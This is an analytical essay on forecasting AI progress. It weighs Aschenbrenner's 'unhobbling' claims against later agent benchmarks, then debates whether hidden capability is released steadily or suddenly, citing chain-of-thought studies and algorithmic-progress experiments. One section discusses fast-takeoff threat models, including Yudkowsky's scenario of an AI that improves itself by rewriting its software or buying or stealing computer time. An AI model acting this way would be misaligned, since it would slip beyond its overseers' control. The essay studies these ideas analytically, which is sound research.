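The interpretation that the essay predicts steady emergence is based on its best-known line, that the forecast "just requires believing in straight lines on a graph". Aschenbrenner wrote that individual discoveries in AI look random while the long-run trend is predictable, which is close to the argument that many small enhancements add up to a smooth line. But he made that remark about training efficiency, for which he had years of measurements.

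He described unhobbling differently. He expected it to bring "step-changes" compared with a chatbot running on a better model. He called long reasoning a "huge overhang" and said that releasing it would mean "an insane jump in capability". His caveats included the possibility that even a simple unhobbling of long reasoning could be a "paradigm-shift" and make AGI arrive sooner, and elsewhere he predicted a "sonic boom" in economic value. He also acknowledged that unhobbling might disappoint and leave the world with expert chatbots instead of expert coworkers.

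These statements are compatible because they concern different quantities. His main graph shows effective compute climbing steadily from 2018 to the late 2020s and, according to its caption, leaves out unhobblings. A later diagram stacks unhobbling on top of the other two sources, but he labelled it a rough illustration. The straight line therefore supports a forecast of better base models, while the forecast that chatbots would become agents depends mainly on unhobbling, which the main graph omits.

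Aschenbrenner gave no annual rate for unhobbling, although some readers have since credited him with half an OOM a year here as well. He had fifteen years of records in a single unit for computing power, but only a handful of unhobbling gains in different units, such as the preferences of raters, the share of problems solved and the length of text a model could read. He described unhobbling's contribution as "roughly similar" to those of computation and efficiency, but this doesn't give a rate either. He estimated that between GPT-2 and GPT-4, efficiency had contributed as little as 1 OOM and computation as much as 4, so unhobbling might have contributed anywhere from 0.25 to 1 OOM a year. He also thought that unhobblings were "likely finite", which is a reason not to extend any trend very far.

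Instead, he asked what a human colleague could do that GPT-4 couldn't, and judged which of those limits looked easy to remove. This can be a good way to predict which abilities will come next, but it is much less reliable for predicting when they will arrive, and it gives no reason to expect them to arrive smoothly.

### Objections from 2024

Some critics said that the essay's OOMs, or orders of magnitude, were an invented unit and asked what quantity they measured. For computing power and efficiency, they measure effective compute, which the essay defines and other researchers had estimated. The objection holds for unhobbling, which the essay never converts into a common unit.

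A related complaint was that nothing could disprove Aschenbrenner's comparison of GPT-4's underlying intelligence to a high-school student's. GPT-4 couldn't do many things that a capable teenager can, but he blamed most of these failures on hobbling, and any other failure could be explained the same way. The complaint would be fair if he had left the hobbles vague, but he named them, suggested how developers might remove them and gave a date.

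Other readers thought the gap between chatbots and agents would be hard to close. One sceptic wrote that longer contexts had helped less than expected because models still lost track of what they were doing. The sceptic argued that a million tokens of output would be useful only if the model stayed on track, and that the essay's suggestion of a little reinforcement learning seemed mostly to restate that problem. In December 2024, after OpenAI announced o3, the successor to o1, the sceptic conceded that longer thinking seemed to improve reasoning, and guessed that Aschenbrenner had known more than he could say.

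In *AI Timelines and National Security*, published on the legal and security site Lawfare, Kannegieter (2024) argued that enhancements work only if the model already has the ability they are meant to release. A web browser won't help a model decide which page to trust, and chain of thought works only if the model chooses the right intermediate questions and answers each one correctly. Kannegieter thought that language models matched patterns and couldn't reason, so they had no reasoning to release. The evidence included GPT-4's accuracy on arithmetic, which never passed 10% once the numbers had five digits, and a set of abstract puzzles called ARC, on which the best model scored 43% and people averaged 84%. Kannegieter also noted that the essay's case for unhobbling often relied on phrases like "it could" and "it actually seems possible".

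The general point is right, since nobody can release an ability that a model doesn't have. But later evidence counts against the claim that models lacked the ability to reason. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a later test in the same series, in a standard scaffold and 99.9% in OpenAI's own, according to Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The 37-point difference also suggests that a scaffold can still matter a great deal for a strong model, at least on an unfamiliar kind of task, despite recent evidence that gains from scaffolds have been shrinking. Kannegieter's other main doubt was that agents would be unreliable, because an agent that makes things up even occasionally will build later work on its own errors. Tests of long tasks show that this doubt has held up better.

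### Long reasoning arrived first

OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, about three months after the essay. The Chinese company DeepSeek followed with R1 in January 2025, and Anthropic later added a similar mode to its Claude models. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a 2026 review of the essay's predictions, credits Aschenbrenner with predicting a kind of model that didn't yet exist. This is a little generous, because he had worked at OpenAI and noted in the essay that people were already working on models that think before they answer. He said he relied on public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and San Francisco gossip. Still, he published the prediction when many informed readers doubted it, and he was right that reinforcement learning would be the method.

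The length of reasoning has since risen most of the way up his table. A chart in Steelman Labs' *Computer use is far from solved* (2026), a post by a start-up that works on the problem, shows agents writing up to about 240,000 tokens per task on a test called OSWorld 2.0. In his conversion, that is a full working week. But the median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, or 9,600 tokens by the same conversion. The agents used up to 25 times that many and still failed most of the tasks. Some of those tokens went on operating the computer, so the comparison isn't exact, but the number of tokens a model writes is clearly not a reliable measure of how much human work it has done.

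Developers have thus released much of the overhang in how long models can run, but less of the overhang in useful work, through a series of models over about two years. Determining whether o1 itself caused a jump requires performance measurements, not just launch dates.

### Computer use took about two years

Anthropic released a test version of computer use in October 2024, four months after the essay. Furze (2026), an education consultant, recalls in *Computer Using AI is Solved* that it ran only inside a virtual machine, with a limited browser and a few programs such as the office software LibreOffice. By September 2026, Furze judged that Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had mostly solved computer use.

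Scores on short tasks support that verdict. OSWorld-Verified tests agents on desktop tasks that typically take a person about two minutes. Several models' reported scores on it are above the human level, according to *cua-speedrun* (2026), a study of how fast such agents work.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 did much worse on longer tasks. The research group XLANG Lab and its collaborators built *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) from 108 workflows that take people about 48 times as long as the older tasks. In one, the agent has to file an expense claim. It must follow a tutorial, work out the right amount from messy receipts, trace the order through email and bank records, react to a new message that changes the task, and ask the user about an inconsistency before submitting. Opus 4.8 had scored 83.5% on the older tasks but completed only 20.6% of the new ones. It earned 54.8% when the researchers gave partial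 credit for each part done correctly.

The agents in *OSWorld 2.0* had little trouble clicking, typing or writing code. They forgot constraints, missed information that arrived midway, guessed when they should have asked the user, and skipped the final check. They spent less than 7% of their effort finding and repairing their own mistakes. These are failures of long reasoning and keeping track of context, so the remaining weakness in computer use lies largely in the other two abilities on Aschenbrenner's list. He had predicted that computer use would be closely tied to long reasoning.

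Scores on the harder test soon rose. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports 72.6% for Astra at about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% at about 75 minutes for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures are probably for partial credit, which would make them comparable to Claude's 54.8% rather than its 20.6%. Different companies ran the tests under different conditions, but the scores suggest that computer use improved substantially from one model to the next rather than starting to work all at once. Aschenbrenner had expected models to gain the ability "in one fell swoop", but the useful version took about two years to develop from a restricted prototype.

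### Onboarding has lagged

Aschenbrenner gave onboarding a single paragraph, and it has proved the hardest of the three to score. The enhancement he suggested, a long context, already existed in June 2024, when Gemini 1.5 Pro could read over a million tokens at once. If that had been all that was missing, onboarding should have followed quickly. More than a year later, around the launch of GPT-5, *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* still listed memory and continuous learning among the functions that AI seemed to lack. The essay acknowledged that this was debatable, since ChatGPT had a form of memory by then, and that its author did not know exactly what was missing.

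Specific Labs' *Real-SWE Benchmark* (2026) tests more directly whether an agent can work within the habits of a particular company. It uses private code licensed from real businesses, each with its own rules and conventions, and includes tasks such as correcting bills or calculating taxes. In September 2026 the best agent, Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's Claude Code scaffold, solved 38.8%. The benchmark has only ten tasks, and an agent might fail one because the programming is hard rather than because it misunderstands the company. It also doesn't give agents the month of experience a new employee would have. Still, the result shows that access to a company's code isn't enough to make an agent a dependable employee.

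The drop-in remote worker would need all three abilities. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's general index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Aschenbrenner's deadline is the end of 2027, so the forecast hasn't failed, but by late 2026 long reasoning and computer use had not been enough to turn a chatbot into a drop-in remote worker.

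## The case for a sudden release

Aschenbrenner expected "step-changes" from unhobbling, but gave no general reason why hidden gains should arrive together. Other writers have given one, and the oldest versions predate language models. The argument has four premises:

1. Unused capability, or unused computing hardware, builds up.
2. One missing piece holds most of it back.
3. Once somebody finds the piece, it is cheap and quick to apply to systems that already exist.
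4. Nobody has found and used the piece earlier.

If all four premises are true, a lot of capability appears at once, but the conclusion depends on every one of them. If no unused capability has built up, there is none to release. If ten pieces each provide part of the gain, it arrives in ten steps. If the piece takes years to apply, the gain takes years too. If people have been using a crude version of it for a while, they have already had part of the benefit.

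The size of the jump depends on how much of the hidden gain one missing piece unlocks and how quickly developers can apply it. As an invented example, suppose the best models improve by 1 order of magnitude (OOM) of effective compute a year, developers set a new record every three months, and existing models have a hidden gain of 3 OOMs. If adding one piece unlocks 80% of that gain and the next record-setting model uses it fully, performance jumps 2.4 years ahead of the trend. If the piece unlocks only 20%, the jump is 0.6 years. If it unlocks 80% but takes three years to apply, each record is only about 0.2 years ahead of the trend from the previous one. Progress then speeds up from 1 OOM a year to 1.8 during those three years, with no large jump.

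### Hardware that waits for software

Muehlhauser and Salamon worry that computers could pile up before the software exists. Bostrom argues that idle hardware lowers recalcitrance, the difficulty of making an AI more intelligent. Both arguments imply a short takeoff, in which AI goes quickly from roughly human level to far beyond it.

The Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg wrote *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), a blog post about a talk with Carl Shulman. They argued that the later human-level AI arrives, the more sudden its effects will be. If hardware is the bottleneck, researchers will build the first such AI as soon as they can afford a big enough computer. It will use nearly all their computing power, and they can add copies only as fast as they can get more hardware. If software is the bottleneck, hardware will keep improving long after it is good enough to run the AI. If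 affordable computing power doubles ten times before the software is ready, a budget that would once have run one AI will run about a thousand.

Sandberg and Shulman thought the evidence suggested that software was the limiting factor. Computing power had grown a billionfold since 1970, and the number of people in computer science had grown twentyfold, without an equally dramatic improvement in AI. Insights often depend on earlier experiments, so 10,000 researchers probably can't do in one year what 1,000 can do in ten. A long period of disappointing AI research could therefore make the eventual breakthrough more dangerous.

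Language models have been closer to the hardware-limited case, because developers have kept training larger models as they could afford more computing power. This leaves less idle hardware for the next language model. But a different kind of AI could use the same data centres. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that if a leading company were willing to bet on a method invented in 2030, it could quickly provide enough computing power to train models the size of a human brain. It also predicts that companies will avoid that bet while language models keep improving with scale. If so, a powerful alternative could take longer to find, while hardware would keep accumulating.

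### Existing models or a new kind of AI

The "missing piece" can mean something that acts on existing models, such as a prompt or a short round of extra training. The capability is then largely in the weights already, and people with access to the model may be able to release it within days. The term can also mean a new kind of AI that runs on existing hardware. In that case, today's models have none of the capability, and developers first have to train the new system.

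Safety testers can search for prompts that unlock hidden capabilities by trying many of them, and they can leave a margin for the ones they miss. But they can't find out what an undiscovered learning method could do by testing a current model. We also learn little about undiscovered learning methods from a prompt that greatly improves GPT-3's performance, and nothing about GPT-3's unused capabilities from the efficiency of the human brain. The boldest predictions of a sudden release are mostly about new kinds of AI, while the best experimental evidence is about existing models.

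### Why nearly complete inventions may do very little

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has defended the sudden view for longer than almost anyone. His argument in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) starts from the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team switched on in Chicago in 1942. A reactor's behavior depends on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows exponentially if k is above 1. Fermi's reactor had a k of 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes.

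The reaction grew that slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerge after a delay. If k had been 1.0006 without counting the delayed neutrons, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. So raising the overall k by about 0.6% would have made the reaction grow 1,200 times as fast. Anyone who had extended the earlier curve without understanding the physics would have had no warning.

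Yudkowsky asked whether an AI that improves itself gets back more ability than it puts in, and how quickly. He did not claim that AI must behave like uranium. An AI that had to wait for new chip factories would improve slowly, just as delayed neutrons slowed the reactor's chain reaction. One that could rewrite its own software, or buy or steal time on existing computers, could improve much faster. Idle hardware could therefore speed up improvement even if it didn't cause the first breakthrough.

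Yudkowsky also debated the question in writing in 2021 with Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who expected somewhat weaker AI to transform the world before extremely powerful AI arrived. Yudkowsky accepted that weaker versions would come first, but not that they would have nearly as much effect. He argued that a system with 19 of the 20 insights it needs may have far less than 95% of the ability. The prototypes the Wright brothers built before their famous aeroplane did not simply fly 80% slower. Nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that had 95% of its ideas and handled 10% as many transactions.

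The disagreement is partly about how a system's parts combine. Progress is steady if each of 20 parts supplies a twentieth of the performance, but if the system needs all 20, performance stays near zero until the last one is discovered, then jumps. The last part will look like the one thing that was missing, although it may be no more important than the others. The sudden view is therefore easier to believe, because it doesn't require any single insight to be exceptionally deep.

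Yudkowsky's most important example was human evolution. Chimpanzees have most of the same brain machinery as humans, and evolution can't have added many genes since the two lines separated. Yet humans can design nuclear plants and spacecraft, which none of their ancestors needed to do. Yudkowsky concluded that a small change to a design can produce abilities in many fields at once. Christiano replied that evolution didn't select for useful inventors, whereas AI developers are trying to make useful AI, so they should find intermediate versions that evolution skipped. Yudkowsky thought this didn't show that such versions exist.

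Yudkowsky's examples show that sudden gains are possible, but he picked them because they were sudden, so they can't show how common such gains are. It's also hard to know beforehand whether a system won't work without its last part or would just work better with it. The enhancements to language models so far look more like optional extras. AlphaCode solved 6.7% of its contest problems before its developers added any of their six techniques, and a chatbot can use a calculator whether or not it can browse the web.

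### A learning method that would need very little computing power

Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies the safety of brain-like AI, made the most specific recent prediction of a sudden release in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He argued that language models lack a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" and that no amount of scaffolding or further training will supply it. He predicted that somebody will eventually discover a different learning method that has it, and that AI will then go from unimpressive to superintelligent, meaning much better than people in essentially every field, within two years and possibly within a single training run.

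The evidence is the human brain. Byrnes describes the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, as more or less one learning algorithm repeated across about 100 million similar units. The design has to fit in a fairly small genome and hasn't changed much since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, yet it has produced farming, science and rockets. No one knows how it works, so there is at least one very powerful learning method that AI researchers haven't found.

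Byrnes guessed that a human-level AI of this kind could run, and even learn from scratch, on about one gaming graphics chip. That is a thousandth of the computation developers were using to train language models in 2022. He thought getting from the first clearly relevant results to superintelligence might take between 0 and 30 person-years of research. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which language models lead to superintelligence, assumes millions of person-years. If Byrnes is right, tens of thousands of groups would have the computers to train such an AI, and the world would already have enough chips to run hundreds of millions of copies.

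Byrnes expects little work to separate an unimpressive brain-like system from a superintelligent one. Language models become useful early because they imitate human text, but Byrnes thinks this also limits how far they can go beyond human knowledge. A brain-like system would have to work things out for itself, as the game-playing program AlphaZero did. AlphaZero took a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled human, but little more to go far past it. Byrnes therefore expects most of the research to happen while the new method still looks useless. If researchers did get stuck, they could draw on about 100,000 papers on the details of the brain, which Byrnes calls a "neuroscience overhang".

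This argument doesn't depend on AI improving itself. In Bostrom's equation, growth is fast when effort is high or recalcitrance is low. Forecasters who expect language models to take off quickly usually assume a huge increase in effort as AIs take over AI research. Byrnes assumes that a new method would make recalcitrance low, so ordinary effort would be enough for fast growth. In a note added in July 2026, he argued that the long series of small algorithmic gains behind language models comes largely from their reliance on data and computation. A brain-like AI would rely much less on either, so its progress needn't follow the same pattern.

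One objection is that somebody would have found such a valuable method already. Byrnes conceded that highly profitable technologies rarely have sudden breakthroughs that could have come many years earlier, but offered a few exceptions, including wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin. He also mentioned the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was still unsolved when he wrote despite a million-dollar prize, which shows that a problem can stay open for a very long time even when the rewards are large. Another objection is that language models will find the new method themselves, making its discovery part of a steady process of AI improving AI. Byrnes expected them to remain just another handy research tool, but said that being wrong about this wouldn't much change his concern, which is about what happens after the discovery.

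The brain shows that a better learning method exists, but not that the first working version will be nearly complete or that researchers will need only a few dozen person-years to finish it. Byrnes presented his figures for computation and research effort as guesses, and he didn't try to defend the computation figure in the post. Even if a short genome can describe the method, decades of unsuccessful research suggest that a simple method can still be hard to find.

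### One added sentence

*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) gives the best small example of a sudden release from existing models. It tested the effect of ending a prompt with "Let's think step by step." The model, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, then wrote out its reasoning. The researchers fed the question and the reasoning back to it with a short phrase asking for the final answer. They gave it no examples and did not change its weights.

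| Test | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| MultiArith: arithmetic problems with several steps | 17.7% | 78.7% |
| GSM8K: harder school mathematics | 10.4% | 40.7% |
| Joining the last letters of four words | 0.2% | 57.6% |
| Following a coin through four possible flips | 12.8% | 91.4% |
| SingleEq: easier arithmetic problems | 74.6% | 78.0% |
| CommonsenseQA: everyday knowledge | 68.8% | 64.6% |

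The sentence helped on problems that need several steps and did little or nothing elsewhere. Some of the gain on the coin test arose because the comparison prompt happened to be worded badly. With a different phrase asking for the answer, the model scored 53.8% without the sentence. The MultiArith result is more reliable, because the same rewording raised the score without the sentence to only 22.7%.

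Almost any phrase that encouraged the model to reason raised its score on MultiArith. "Let's think about this logically" raised it to 74.5%, and even "Let's think" raised it to 57.5%. With "Don't think. Just feel." the model scored only 18.8%, and with "Abrakadabra!" it scored 15.5%. None of these phrases contains any arithmetic, so the model must already have had most of the ability it needed to solve the problems. A later automated search for better wording, described in *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022), added little. It found a longer version of "Let's think step by step" that raised the score from 78.7% to 82.0%.

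This is close to what the sudden view predicts. The capability was already there, a trivial change released most of it, and anyone with access to the model could use it the same day. But researchers had found parts of the technique earlier. Some had trained models to write out intermediate steps as early as 2017. In 2021, two other researchers published the prompt "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps" but didn't measure its effect across different tasks. When Kojima and colleagues tested that prompt, the model scored 72.2% on MultiArith, so most of the gain had been available for about a year before anyone measured it.

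The added sentence didn't set records either. Prompting with worked examples, a method other researchers had published four months earlier, brought the same model to 93.0% on MultiArith. On GSM8K, a fine-tuned GPT-3 with a verifier to choose among its answers had already reached 55%, compared with 40.7% for the added sentence. The jump was very large only in comparison with how people usually prompted the model.

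### The larger the model, the larger the gain

The worked examples came from Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They put eight sample problems in the prompt, each with its reasoning written out, and compared this with giving only the answers to the same problems. Google's largest PaLM model, with 540 billion weights, scored 17.9% on GSM8K with only the answers and 56.9% with the reasoning, narrowly beating the earlier record of 55%.

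The gain from written reasoning disappeared when the model wrote a row of dots instead, which gave it extra computation without any content. It also disappeared when the model gave its answer before its reasoning. So the model seems to have used the written steps to reach the answer.

Chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning before it answers, did not help models with fewer than about 100 billion weights, and it made most of those with fewer than 10 billion worse. The smaller models wrote fluent reasoning that made no sense. When asked how many 6-inch pieces there are in 4 feet of wire, a PaLM model with 62 billion weights multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24. The largest PaLM converted 4 feet to 48 inches, divided by 6 and got 8. The researchers read 45 of the smaller model's mistakes and found that the larger one corrected many of them, including misunderstandings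 of the question and missing steps. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) reports that this prompting starts to help at about 10²³ arithmetic operations of training.

Both sides can use this result. It supports the sudden view by showing that capability can build up unseen. Larger models were much better at reasoning, but with ordinary prompts their scores on these problems stayed almost flat. Anyone watching only those scores would have missed the improvement until researchers tried a new prompt. Wei and colleagues concluded that ordinary prompting gives only a lower bound on what a model can do.

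The same result also supports the steady view, because the prompt was never enough by itself. It would have done almost nothing for GPT-2 in 2019, and anyone who had used it from the beginning would have seen its benefits grow as developers built larger models. The size of the jump therefore depended on how long the discovery lagged behind the models that could use it. GPT-3, the first widely known model large enough, appeared in 2020, and the worked examples followed in January 2022, so this overhang had less than two years to build up. If an equally simple trick went undiscovered through ten years of model growth, finding it could release far more capability.

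### The premises in dispute

Few people dispute that enhancements to existing models are cheap and quick to apply. The disagreement is mostly about the other premises, including how much of a gain comes from a single enhancement. Even chain of thought produced only about half of the largest PaLM model's gain on GSM8K. Adding a sentence to the prompt raised the model's score from 12.5% to 43.0%, and choosing the most common of many answers then raised it to 70.1%.

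People also disagree about whether a powerful piece could stay hidden for long. Christiano thinks that developers competing to build useful AI will generally find such things early, in cruder forms. One reader of *Foom & Doom 1* objected that this reasoning applies to new kinds of AI as well as to language models, and that Byrnes hadn't answered it convincingly. Byrnes replied that steady progress requires a bottleneck that takes years to remove, and that he can't see what it would be for a brain-like AI.

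It is also often unclear whether the model already had the capability. A successful prompt shows that it did, but a better score after reasoning training could reflect either an existing ability or a new one. Developers have to build up a new ability through training, so how suddenly it appears depends on how fast that training works.

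## Whether one enhancement can outweigh all the others

Hidden capability will emerge in modest steps if most enhancements are modest, but if one is sometimes worth more than all the others together, capability can jump whenever someone finds it. Average progress can be the same in both cases, so a forecaster can't tell from the average which to expect.

### Two ways to gain one order of magnitude a year

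Suppose that enhancements keep their full effect when combined, so that their gains multiply and their orders of magnitude (OOMs) add. In one imaginary world, developers find ten enhancements in an average year, each worth 0.1 OOM, or a factor of about 1.26. In another, they find one in an average year, worth a full OOM. Discoveries arrive at random in both worlds, independently of each other and at a constant average rate, which statisticians call a Poisson process. If λ is the average number of discoveries a year and s is the size of each in OOMs, then

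average gain per year = λs

standard deviation = s√λ

chance of a year with no gain = e^(−λ)

The standard deviation measures how far a typical year falls from the average.

| | Ten small gains a year | One large gain a year |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 1 OOM | 1 OOM |
| Standard deviation | 0.32 OOM | 1 OOM |
| Chance of a year with no gain | 0.005% | 37% |
| Chance of a year with 2 OOMs or more | 0.3% | 26% |

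In the world of large gains, more than a third of years have no gain and a quarter have at least double the average, even though the underlying research hasn't changed. Longer periods are easier to predict in both worlds because good and bad luck partly cancel out. Over ten years, the average gain is 10 OOMs, with a standard deviation of 1 OOM for small gains and 3.2 OOMs for large ones.

### When sizes are very unequal

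Real enhancements vary widely in size. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson 2025) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as writing that leading companies regularly find gains of about 1.2×, sometimes 2× and occasionally 10×. In OOMs these are 0.08, 0.3 and 1. One 10× gain is therefore worth about thirteen 1.2× gains, so the large gains contribute more in total than the small ones only if companies find fewer than about thirteen small gains for each large one.

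A distribution of sizes is heavy-tailed if very large values are rare but still common enough to make up much of the total. The standard example is a power law, in which the chance that a gain exceeds a size x is

P(size > x) = (m/x)^a

where m is the smallest possible gain and a lower value of a means a heavier tail. If a is 3, only one gain in 1,000 is more than ten times the smallest. If a is 0.5, almost one in three is. When a is below 1, the largest gain remains comparable to all the others combined, however many people collect. At 0.5, the total in a long record averages only about twice the largest single gain. Past averages are then a poor guide, since the next record-breaking gain can change them completely.

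For one enhancement to outweigh all the others, the sizes of the gains must be heavy-tailed when measured in orders of magnitude (OOMs). If the multipliers follow a power law, their logarithms follow an exponential distribution, which has a much lighter tail. The largest of 100 such gains would supply only about 5% of the total OOMs on average. A list of multipliers, such as one 10× gain and several 1.2× gains, therefore makes progress look more concentrated than it is in OOMs.

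Older fields of computing contain both patterns. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) uses textbooks and more than a thousand papers to trace 113 families of algorithms, each for one well-defined problem, such as sorting a list. About half the families hardly improved, while 14% improved enormously. A typical family had only one or two improvements after its first algorithm, so it went through long periods without progress, broken by a few jumps. But the study counts only discoveries that change how quickly the work grows with the size of the problem, so it leaves out programmers' steady tuning.

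A 2013 survey by Grace covered whole programs for chess, Go, physics simulation and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving. Grace concluded that their performance tended to improve incrementally, in a fairly smooth curve over several years, according to *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). A whole program combines many techniques, so its performance can improve smoothly even if each technique improves in steps. AI models are more like whole programs than single algorithms, so they are more likely to follow the smoother pattern.

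### Enhancements that overlap or need each other

Both worlds in the model assume that gains simply multiply. For two enhancements with separate gains g₁ and g₂, a more realistic formula is

G = g₁ × g₂ × h

h equals 1 if the two work independently and is below 1 if they fix the same weakness. For example, two prompts that each triple a model's efficiency by making it check its arithmetic may only triple it when used together, in which case h is one third.

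The gains from different improvements can overlap a lot. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the study of initial training mentioned earlier, compared a modern language model with a version in which the researchers had reversed four improvements made since 2017. Multiplying the separate gains gives 3.55×, but the four improvements together gave only 1.33×. The researchers compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine may perform worse there than in a Model T because the parts around it don't fit. Swapping parts one at a time therefore exaggerates how much each new part contributed.

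The gains from better training text and better model designs overlap too. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) trained small models with combinations of the public text collections and model recipes typical of each year from 2019 to 2025. Newer text alone gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12×, and newer recipes alone gave 3.7×. Multiplying these gives about 44×, but the measured gain from changing both was only about 15× over the six years, or 1.57× a year. Patel and Han still describe the two as mostly independent, because adding a text effect to a recipe effect explained 88% of the variation in test scores. But that figure covers the whole grid of combinations, and it can be high even if combining the best text with the best recipe gives much less than the product of their separate gains. The estimates are also noisy, since only one model was trained for each combination.

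When enhancements overlap, later ones add less than they would alone, which usually smooths progress. Enhancements that need each other, like the parts of Yudkowsky's nearly complete inventions, have the opposite effect, because h is above 1. For example, a program that picks the best of 100 answers is useless if the model writes only one, and having 100 answers helps little if you can't tell which is right. Each enhancement alone has a gain of about 1, so whichever comes second appears to produce the whole improvement.

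Some enhancements depend on a larger model rather than on another enhancement, as chain of thought did. Reinforcement learning is probably one of them, because it rewards successes, and a model too weak to succeed produces nothing to reward. Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *The Least Understood Driver of AI* (2026), suggests that training GPT-2 on human preferences or long reasoning would probably have been a waste of time, although both became very important for GPT-4 and GPT-5. James Tillman reaches a similar view of reasoning training in Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), but found no conclusive evidence. An enhancement that depends on scale might be worth 3× if developers find it today and 100× if they find it only after models have become much larger.

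### A few changes account for most of the measured progress

Nobody has tested the full set of enhancements to finished models to measure how much each one contributes. The best experiments of this kind concern initial training, where researchers can change one ingredient and see how much less computation a model needs to predict text equally well.

An earlier statistical study had estimated that better algorithms made the training of language models 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* investigates which algorithms were responsible. The researchers began with a tiny Transformer, the type of neural network behind GPT models, and replaced its modern components one at a time with older ones. Most of the differences were small. Rescaling the network's internal signals at an earlier point gave the largest gain, 1.87×. A better rule for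 adjusting the weights gave 1.67×, a better way of encoding word order gave 1.44×, and different schedules for the size of the weight adjustments gave less than 1.05×. All the changes tested at this scale, including the Transformer itself, gave a combined gain of less than 10×.

The researchers then trained models at a range of sizes, up to about 29 million weights, and compared Transformers with LSTMs, the earlier type of network that Transformers replaced. An LSTM reads a text in order and carries forward a running summary, whereas a Transformer can compare all the words at once. For both types, the avoidable part of the prediction error fell with training computation C along a curve of the form

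avoidable error = A × C^(−α)

The exponent α was 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so ten times the computation removed about 19% of the Transformer's avoidable error and 14% of the LSTM's. The gap between them widened as the models grew. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the Transformer to reach a fairly high level of error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one.

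Extending the curves to the amount of computation typical of notable models in 2023 gave these results:

| Change | Gain at 2023 scale | Share of total OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to Transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and amount of training text | 3.7× | 16% |
| Other changes included | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | About 3,360× | 100% |

By this estimate, a single change, the Transformer, outweighed all the others. On the same curves, its advantage was already about 77× at the amount of computation used in 2017. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) gives a lower figure of 20× to 50×, based on the original translation tests, which compared the Transformer with the best rival systems of the day. Either figure is well over one OOM.

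Much of the later progress also came from the Transformer, because its advantage kept growing as developers trained larger models. A fixed modern design appears to become 63% more efficient every year relative to LSTMs, just because developers train it with more computation, but it doesn't improve at all relative to an ordinary Transformer. Using an earlier version of these figures, Forethought gives an efficiency gain of 21,400× by 2025, compared with 155× if training had stayed at 10¹⁸ operations, a tiny amount by recent standards. One large discovery and a steady supply of new chips can therefore produce a smooth line on a chart of algorithmic progress, even with few further discoveries.

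The exact numbers are not very reliable. Ho points out that the experiments used at most about 10¹⁸ operations, so the researchers had to extrapolate by several orders of magnitude. If the difference between the two exponents is 25% larger or smaller, the total can be anywhere from 485× to 35,860×, even when the curves still match the small-scale measurements. The two scale-dependent changes supplied most of the gain in every version the researchers tried, so the finding that progress was concentrated in those changes is more credible than the estimate of total progress. The total also excludes improvements in training text, which other estimates suggest were large.

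Records of released models can't easily settle whether one enhancement can outweigh all the others. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which estimates algorithmic progress from such records, had too few models of widely different sizes to test whether gains depend on scale.

### Changes that hurt small models

Sanderson and colleagues, at the University of Chicago's XLab, tried to test directly whether the benefit of a change depends on scale. They trained two small versions of GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million weights, for 50,000 steps each. They had predicted from earlier papers which changes would help at any size and which would help only in large models. Figures below 1 mean the change made training less efficient.

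| Change | Expected to help | Gain at 50 million weights | Gain at 110 million weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | At any size | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | At any size | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both, plus FlashAttention | At any size | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | In large models | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | In large models | 0.52 | 0.96 |

The first three changes barely overlapped. Multiplying their separate gains gives 3.65 for the smaller model, close to the measured combined gain of 3.48. But the combined gain fell by almost half in the larger model, so it seems to depend on scale. The two forms of attention, which reduce the work or memory needed to compare words, went from harmful in the smaller model to roughly neutral in the larger one.

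In the guest post for Epoch AI's newsletter, Josephson, who worked on the study, concluded that changes that need a lot of computation have supplied "perhaps ~99%" of the total gain over the years. The experiments can't support that figure, because neither form of attention was better than neutral, and the large gains used to reach it come from other people's papers. Two data points are also too few to show a trend reliably. The results are hard to reconcile with each other, since the larger model with sparse attention finished with a lower error than the unmodified one and so should have scored at least 1.

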